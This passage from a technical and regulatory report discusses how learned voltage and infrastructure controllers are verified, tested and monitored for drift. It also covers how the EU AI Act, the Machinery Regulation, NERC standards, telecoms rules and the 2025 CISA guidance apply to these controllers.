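Their results show how little a test set can reveal. The table gives the largest voltage violation, as a share of nominal voltage, for two versions of a network on the 793-bus grid.

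| Training | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 53 |
| With a worst-case penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The ordinary network did better in the tests, but its guarantee was useless. A violation of 53 times the nominal voltage is unrealistic, and the figure mainly reflects how loose the verifier's bounds were. The penalty reduced the guaranteed maximum violation to 0.35 times the nominal voltage, which is still far too much for operation. The true worst case for the network trained with the penalty is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.35.

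"Verified" in this work therefore usually means that the researchers have proved a maximum for how far the network can exceed a limit, not that it always stays within it. In a few cases they did prove that it stays within the limit. On a 57-bus grid, for example, the penalised network can't overload any line, judged by the voltages it predicts.

That last condition matters because the verifier checks the voltages that the network predicts at every bus. On the 793-bus grid, those voltages matched the active power of individual loads only to about 85% on average, and the reactive power to 72%. The real grid has to supply the real loads, so its voltages would differ from the ones in the proof. Giraud and colleagues also tested a design that predicts only generator settings and leaves the voltages to a conventional power-flow program. This design matches every load exactly, but it comes with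 no guarantee about line overloads because the verifier can't analyse the program's repeated calculations.

The proofs are also limited to loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values on a grid with a fixed layout. A line outage changes the layout, so a new proof would be needed.

Work on larger grids makes narrower claims. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) covers grids with up to 1,354 buses, but it uses a simplified model and verifies how much more the neural network's solution can cost than the cheapest one.

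Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, scaled to a grid with 9,241 buses by checking each answer as it arrived, with no proof in advance. One network proposes a generation plan, and another calculates a figure that no workable plan can cost less than. If the plan costs $1.01 million and this figure is $1 million, the plan is at most 1% more expensive than the cheapest possible one. If the gap between the two is too large, a conventional solver takes over. With a permitted gap of 2%, the combination was more than 1,000 times as fast as the solver alone.

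This is a strong guarantee about cost but not about safety, because the underlying problem allows overloaded lines at a high price. The principle could also be useful for safety, provided there is time for the fallback, because checking one answer is much easier than proving something about every possible answer.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What remains open |
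|---|---|---|
| Random tests of a fixed version | The failure probability is below a stated limit, with stated confidence | Very low rates, new conditions and later versions |
| Records from service | The same, including conditions that nobody thought to test | Clustered failures, and commands that a safeguard changed |
| Simulation | A particular failure can occur, or the failure rate in the simulator is low | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
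| Proof about the network | No input in the range produces a forbidden command | Whether the permitted commands suit the feeder |
| Proof that includes the feeder | The modelled voltage stays within limits despite stated disturbances | Errors in the model, and inputs outside the range |
| Check of each answer in service | This answer meets the condition | Conditions that the check leaves out |

A utility can choose its safety claim to fit the evidence it can get. In the earlier example with a SIL 2 relay, the controller must not trigger the relay more than once in ten years. By the 3/λ rule, showing this takes 30 years of running without a trigger, which 30 similar feeders could provide in one year. The feeders would need to be far enough apart to have different weather, and the utility could not retrain the controller during that year. If the controller has to keep the voltage safe by itself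 at SIL 3, the same 30 feeders would need more than a century to provide the evidence.

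## What do laws and regulators require before and after deployment?

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor North America generally requires a utility to get approval for the learned part of a voltage controller before installing it. The EU's AI Act will set requirements for some of these controllers from December 2027. Grid standards in North America and telecoms rules in both Europe and North America already bind operators, but they mostly concern security, procedures and outages. The most detailed official advice on learned software in industrial plants is voluntary.

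### When is infrastructure AI high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies most of its safety duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift. More important for utilities is Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

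The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interpret this list. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and no final version appears to have followed. According to the law firm briefing McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), infrastructure AI is high-risk under the draft only if it meets all of these conditions:

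- The provider intends it as a safety component.
- It helps to manage or operate infrastructure in one of the listed sectors.
- The organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU directive.

The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. A utility can ask for compliance with the high-risk requirements in its purchasing documents without having to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity.

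The table gives some of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that accompanies the draft.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand or grid imbalances |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
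| Water | Acting as a pressure sensor | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting maintenance for a pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a data centre | Optimising a network or predicting its load |

The Commission's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. Anomaly detection is high-risk in one example, where it supports decisions about critical functions, but not in another, where a human operator checks the anomalies. The Commission also excludes a system that warns the control room of coming outages, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning does not cover missed warnings, which could leave an operator who relies on the system unprepared.

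Forecasts of grid imbalances are also excluded, although the Commission accepts that a wrong forecast can affect grid stability. An STPA would still have to include these forecasts.

Two months after the draft came out, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

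That exception could determine how the Act applies to the feeder's voltage controller. If the controller only saves energy and a separate relay covers every hazard it can cause, it is probably not a safety component. If the feeder relies on its inverters to keep voltage within limits, a failure could damage equipment or start a fire, so the controller probably is a safety component, regardless of the purpose the supplier states. ISO/IEC TR 5469 draws a similar line between usage levels C and A1.

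### What must the provider show, and by when?

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A utility that trains its own controller can be both.

For a high-risk system, the provider has to:

- manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life
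- use relevant and sufficiently representative data
- write technical documentation and instructions
- make the system log events automatically
- allow effective human oversight
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The Act does not define "appropriate" with a failure rate or prescribe STPA or any other hazard analysis. A provider could use a SIL target and an STPA as evidence, or something else.

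Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, providers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance through an internal procedure, without an independent assessment body. The European Commission can change this later if self-assessment proves ineffective.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
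|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Once one unit is on the market, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer that sells a single learned inverter in November 2027 could sell thousands of identical ones in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The manufacturer also has a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed, because a significant redesign would end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

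### Warehouse robots under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers warehouse robots. It requires an independent body to assess, before sale, safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A robot's learned safety component can therefore face stricter outside checks than one in a power grid.

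The rule applies only to machine learning that performs a safety function. A robot with a learned route planner and a conventional safety scanner would not need the independent assessment for its planner. The robot in TR 5469's example might need it, because its neural network estimates distances and can trigger the protective stop.

Whether the rule covers a network with fixed parameters depends on what "self-evolving" means. On a narrow reading, the term covers only components that keep learning after sale, which would exclude such a network. On a broad reading, it covers any behaviour that comes from training. The narrow reading would make the rule rather odd, because TR 5469 does not allow learning in service for anything that affects a safety function, so the law would require independent assessment mainly for designs that the technical guidance already rules out.

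Manufacturers also have to assess foreseeable hazards from intended changes in the machine's behaviour over time. The machine has to stay within its defined task and movement space, its safety software has to record data on its decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Conventional limits can keep a robot out of an aisle, but it is much harder to predict how a large network will behave after a year of further learning.

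Under the 2026 amendments, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under both laws. But the new requirements may not apply until August 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply.

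### Grid standards in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Most Canadian provinces enforce them too. The standards cover the bulk grid, broadly equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, but exclude local distribution, so they don't apply to a learned controller on a neighbourhood feeder.

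NERC's mandatory standards do not appear to mention machine learning. A NERC white paper discusses AI but is not binding. Learned software on the bulk grid must still comply with general rules, including those in the table.

| Standard | What operators must do | Consequence for learned software |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010 | Record the software on important control systems, authorise changes and check security controls afterwards | Installing a learned program is a change, but the checks concern security and not the quality of its commands |
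| TOP-010 | Have a procedure for the quality of the data and analysis used to assess the grid in real time | The procedure has to cover a learned program that does part of this analysis |
| PRC-012 | Submit new or functionally modified remedial action schemes for review before using them | The review would cover a learned scheme |

There is some doubt about whether CIP-010 covers retraining. An operator might treat a file of new parameters as data rather than software, and so not send it through the change process. Cloudflare's outage showed that this can be risky.

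PRC-012 comes closest to requiring a review of what a controller does. It covers remedial action schemes, which detect particular conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator. The organisation that oversees the regional grid must review a scheme's design before it goes into service, normally within four months. Any change to the scheme's logic, other than correcting an error, requires another review. Retraining a learned controller would probably count as a change to the logic, which would make monthly updates impractical.

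But the definition of these schemes refers to "predetermined" conditions, which fits a written rule better than a neural network. It also excludes controllers that regulate voltage with equipment and measurements at their own substation, so a learned controller of this kind could avoid the review.

### Do telecoms rules cover learned control?

Telecoms rules cover learned control only indirectly. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires network operators to manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties apply whether the cause is a cyber-attack, a deleted filter or a learned app. Operators do not need approval before deploying the app.

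The US Federal Communications Commission has long required operators to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and potentially affect 900,000 user-minutes. If a learned app wrongly switched off cells that serve 30,000 people, the outage would reach that threshold after half an hour. If two apps instead halved everyone's data speed, as in Brach del Prever and colleagues' tests, the slowdown might never be reported if people could still connect.

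The AI Act may not fill this gap. The Commission's draft examples exclude network optimisation, and the 2026 amendments exclude products that need independent assessment only because of radio interference or spectrum use. An app that can switch off a cell might still be a safety component, because its failure could block emergency calls, but the draft examples do not cover this case.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

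On 3 December 2025, CISA, Australia's ASD and seven other agencies published guidance that applies to all these sectors but creates no legal duties. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether AI suits the plant, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

The guidance uses the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels, to describe where AI is or could be useful.

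| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Provide data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
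| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improve workflows and analyse plant data |

A learned inverter controller belongs at level 1. The examples at levels 2 and 3 give information or advice, similar to the tools grid operators describe publicly. Language models are typical of levels 4 and 5, and the agencies advise that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies recommend setting failsafe thresholds for performance and safety at which the plant returns to a non-AI system. They also recommend that operators add the AI's possible failures, and instructions for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. The guidance does not suggest values for the thresholds. On a feeder, the switch back would also have to be gradual.

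The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the plant. This works well for a forecasting tool, but a controller has to send commands back. Running a voltage controller's neural network on the inverter itself would avoid this problem.

They also advise operators to negotiate contracts under which suppliers:

- disclose where their products contain AI
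- report signs that the AI could take inappropriate action
- let the operator switch AI features off

A utility with these terms would at least know which inverters contain a learned controller.

### When does a changed controller need a new assessment?

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

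A provider can therefore plan for retraining. For the feeder, the plan might allow new parameters if the inputs stay the same, the command changes by at most 0.5 kilovars per volt, and the new version passes every earlier test. Systems that keep learning in service can also change without a new assessment, but only in ways the provider has determined and documented beforehand. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment.

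CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad plan reduces later work. But infrastructure providers assess themselves, so nobody outside the company has to check in advance whether the evidence justifies the plan. CERRE is a think tank, and companies including Apple and Microsoft supported the project.

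CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimate to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update improves the first system but changes what its scores mean. The alarm system may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. A better demand forecast could affect a voltage controller in the same way.

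Engineers should reopen the hazard analysis without waiting for a legal trigger. The table lists suggested parts of an STPA to revisit. Its last column is an interpretation of the Act's definition, which no court has tested on a grid controller.

| Change | Part of the STPA to revisit | New assessment under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with the same inputs and limits | Loss scenarios in the training, and all tests | Not if the provider planned it |
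| A new weather-forecast input | Control structure and feedback | Probably, if unplanned and compliance is affected |
| Permission to switch capacitors as well | Unsafe control actions and everything after them | Probably, unless the first assessment covered it |
| More inverters on the same feeder | Interactions between controllers | Unclear, because the AI itself has not changed |
| A supplier updates the demand forecast | Loss scenarios that involve the forecast | Possibly not for the controller |

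### Who is answerable when a vendor changes the model?

A vendor that releases a new version normally remains the provider and must ensure that the version complies. A utility can become the provider if it substantially modifies the model, for example by retraining it outside the vendor's plan, or if it turns an ordinary forecasting tool into a high-risk safety component.

The original vendor must then give the utility enough documentation to assess compliance, information on known failures and limitations, and access for testing. The 2026 amendments added this list and made breaches subject to fines. But a vendor can avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A utility that intends to adapt a product should check for that statement before buying it.

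None of this transfers the operator's duties to the vendor. If an update destabilises a transmission network, the grid operator still has to comply with NERC's standards. The safest arrangement is a contract that lets the operator test each version, delay it, and go back to the previous one.

### Monitoring for drift and reporting incidents

CISA defines drift as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data. The agencies suggest statistical process control, which raises an alarm when a measurement moves outside its normal range. Suppose a learned voltage forecast has an average error of zero, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 volts. A common rule raises an alarm when the average of n errors exceeds

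3σ / √n

With a reading every five minutes, and assuming independent forecast errors, the alarm limit is about 0.09 volts for the daily average error and 0.016 volts for the 30-day average. If a two-hour line outage makes the forecast 5 volts too high, the daily average rises by 0.42 volts and triggers the alarm, but the 30-day average rises by only 0.014 volts and stays below its limit. The daily alarm could still come hours after the outage, so the feeder also needs a check on each reading.

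The agencies also recommend continuously updating models with new plant data. This may correct drift, but each new version restarts the count of failure-free operation, so it would often be better to retrain only when monitoring shows a problem.

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents caused by their high-risk systems. These include death, serious harm to health or property, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The deadline for reporting such a disruption is two days. The word "irreversible" could exclude many grid and telecoms failures. Spain had its power back 16 hours after the Iberian blackout, so a similar event caused by a learned controller might be reportable only because of the injuries or damage it caused.

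### Which duties can no current method fully meet?

The hardest duty is probably to foresee hazards from self-evolving behaviour. A manufacturer can limit a robot's speed and movement in advance, but no test of a large network today shows what it will have learned a year from now.

Providers also cannot get representative data on the rarest events, such as the Iberian blackout. The AI Act requires data to be complete and error-free only "to the best extent possible", so a provider can comply without having any example of the disturbance that matters most.

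Human oversight can't prevent every loss either, because a learned controller could destabilise the grid faster than an operator can react.

Auditors may also want to know why a controller gave a particular command. Logs can record the model version, readings and command, which is enough to replay a decision but not to explain it. CISA and its partners leave open whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants.

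Neither the law nor the methods settle who is responsible for combinations of systems. A forecast supplier, an inverter manufacturer and an app developer can each comply with the AI Act even if their products together make a network unstable. CERRE leaves open how to divide responsibility in such cases. Only the network operator is likely to see all the products at once, and it may not have access to the models.
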